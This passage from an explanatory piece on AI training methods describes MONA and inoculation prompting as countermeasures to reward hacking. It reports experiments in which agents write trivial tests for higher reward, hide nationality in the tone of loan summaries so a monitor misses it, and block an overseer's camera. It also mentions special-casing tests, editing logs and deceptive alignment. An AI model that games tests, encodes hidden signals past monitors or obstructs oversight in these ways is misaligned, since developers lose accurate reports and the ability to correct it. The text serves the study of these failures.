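Ordinary training pushes the agent towards trivial tests, because they lead to a reward of 1.9 instead of 1.5. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 0.9 when the agent writes them, so training doesn't favour the trivial ones.

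The results matched this reasoning. In ten runs of each method, agents trained in the ordinary way learned to write tests that all had the same answer. They scored highly in training, but their programs did badly on good tests the researchers had held back. MONA's agents received the same feedback, but earned less reward in training and did better on the held-back tests. They also sometimes tried trivial tests, but training did not reinforce this. The prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and Farquhar and colleagues believe this subtly affected what the model explored.

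In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decide on each loan from its own summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One agent described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality found almost none. Agents trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

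The hidden signals came back when Farquhar and colleagues broke the rule against judging by results, basing approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The agent could no longer cooperate with its later self, but it could still influence the frozen copy.

A third experiment used a camera, as in Cohen's argument. An agent on a grid earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. The agent could block the camera with one box, then push both boxes in and earn 2, minus a small penalty for each step. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

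MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. The coding agent can still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It can also try to make a bad plan look good to the overseer to win approval. The agent will also miss excellent strategies that no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. Because MONA rules out such strategies, they did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

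The MONA paper proves that an agent maximising MONA's objective has no incentive to control later rewards. The proof applies to the objective, and a network trained on it may want something else. A model could have learned to favour long-term cheating in earlier training, and MONA would not necessarily remove that preference. *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly warns that gradient descent might produce a deceptively aligned agent even when the aim is to produce a short-sighted one.

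### Giving permission to cheat

If designers cannot prevent a cheat, they may still be able to influence what the model learns from it. *Inoculation prompting*, introduced in 2025, adds an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour. For example, designers might tell the coding agent to pass the tests by any means, including special cases. They remove the instruction after training.

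Inoculation prompting is nearly the reverse of the experiment in which GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat from honest answers. That experiment left the prompt that had encouraged cheating out of training. Inoculation prompting may train on dishonest answers, but it includes a prompt that explains why they are dishonest.

A small model shows how this could work. Let the log-odds that the agent cheats be

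a + bx

where x is 1 if the prompt permits cheating and 0 otherwise. The number a measures the agent's general tendency to cheat, and b measures how much permission adds. Suppose the agent cheats 10% of the time without permission, and training rewards cheating until the agent does it 99% of the time.

If the prompt never mentions cheating, all of the change goes into a, and the agent also cheats 99% of the time after release. Suppose instead that the prompt permits cheating, and this alone raises the rate to 80% before training. Training then has less to change, and ordinary gradient steps split the change equally between a and b. When the designers remove the permission, the agent cheats about 36% of the time. If permission had raised the initial rate to 98%, the agent would cheat about 14% of the time after release. In this model, inoculation works best when the instruction already produces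 most of the behaviour.

The instruction also changes what the reward is evidence of. When an agent can earn a 1 by cheating against the designers' wishes, training favours agents that care about the score over agents that care about the instructions. If the instructions allow the cheat, both kinds of agent can earn the 1, so this pressure towards reward-seeking disappears. But training then doesn't discourage reward-seeking either, so an agent that already seeks reward could keep doing so.

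MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked reward hacking to wider misbehaviour. They found that presenting the hacking as acceptable during training largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to hack. This suggests that what a model learns from hacking depends partly on whether the hacking breaks the rules the model was given.

Unlike current-reward-function optimisation, inoculation does not require access to the agent's objective, but its designers need to know roughly which cheats to expect. If the prompt permits special cases in the code and the agent discovers how to edit the log, the permission may not cover the edit, and training would reinforce it like any other successful action. The agent also still knows how to cheat, and a customer's request to "just make the tests pass" may resemble the training prompt closely enough to trigger the cheating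 again.
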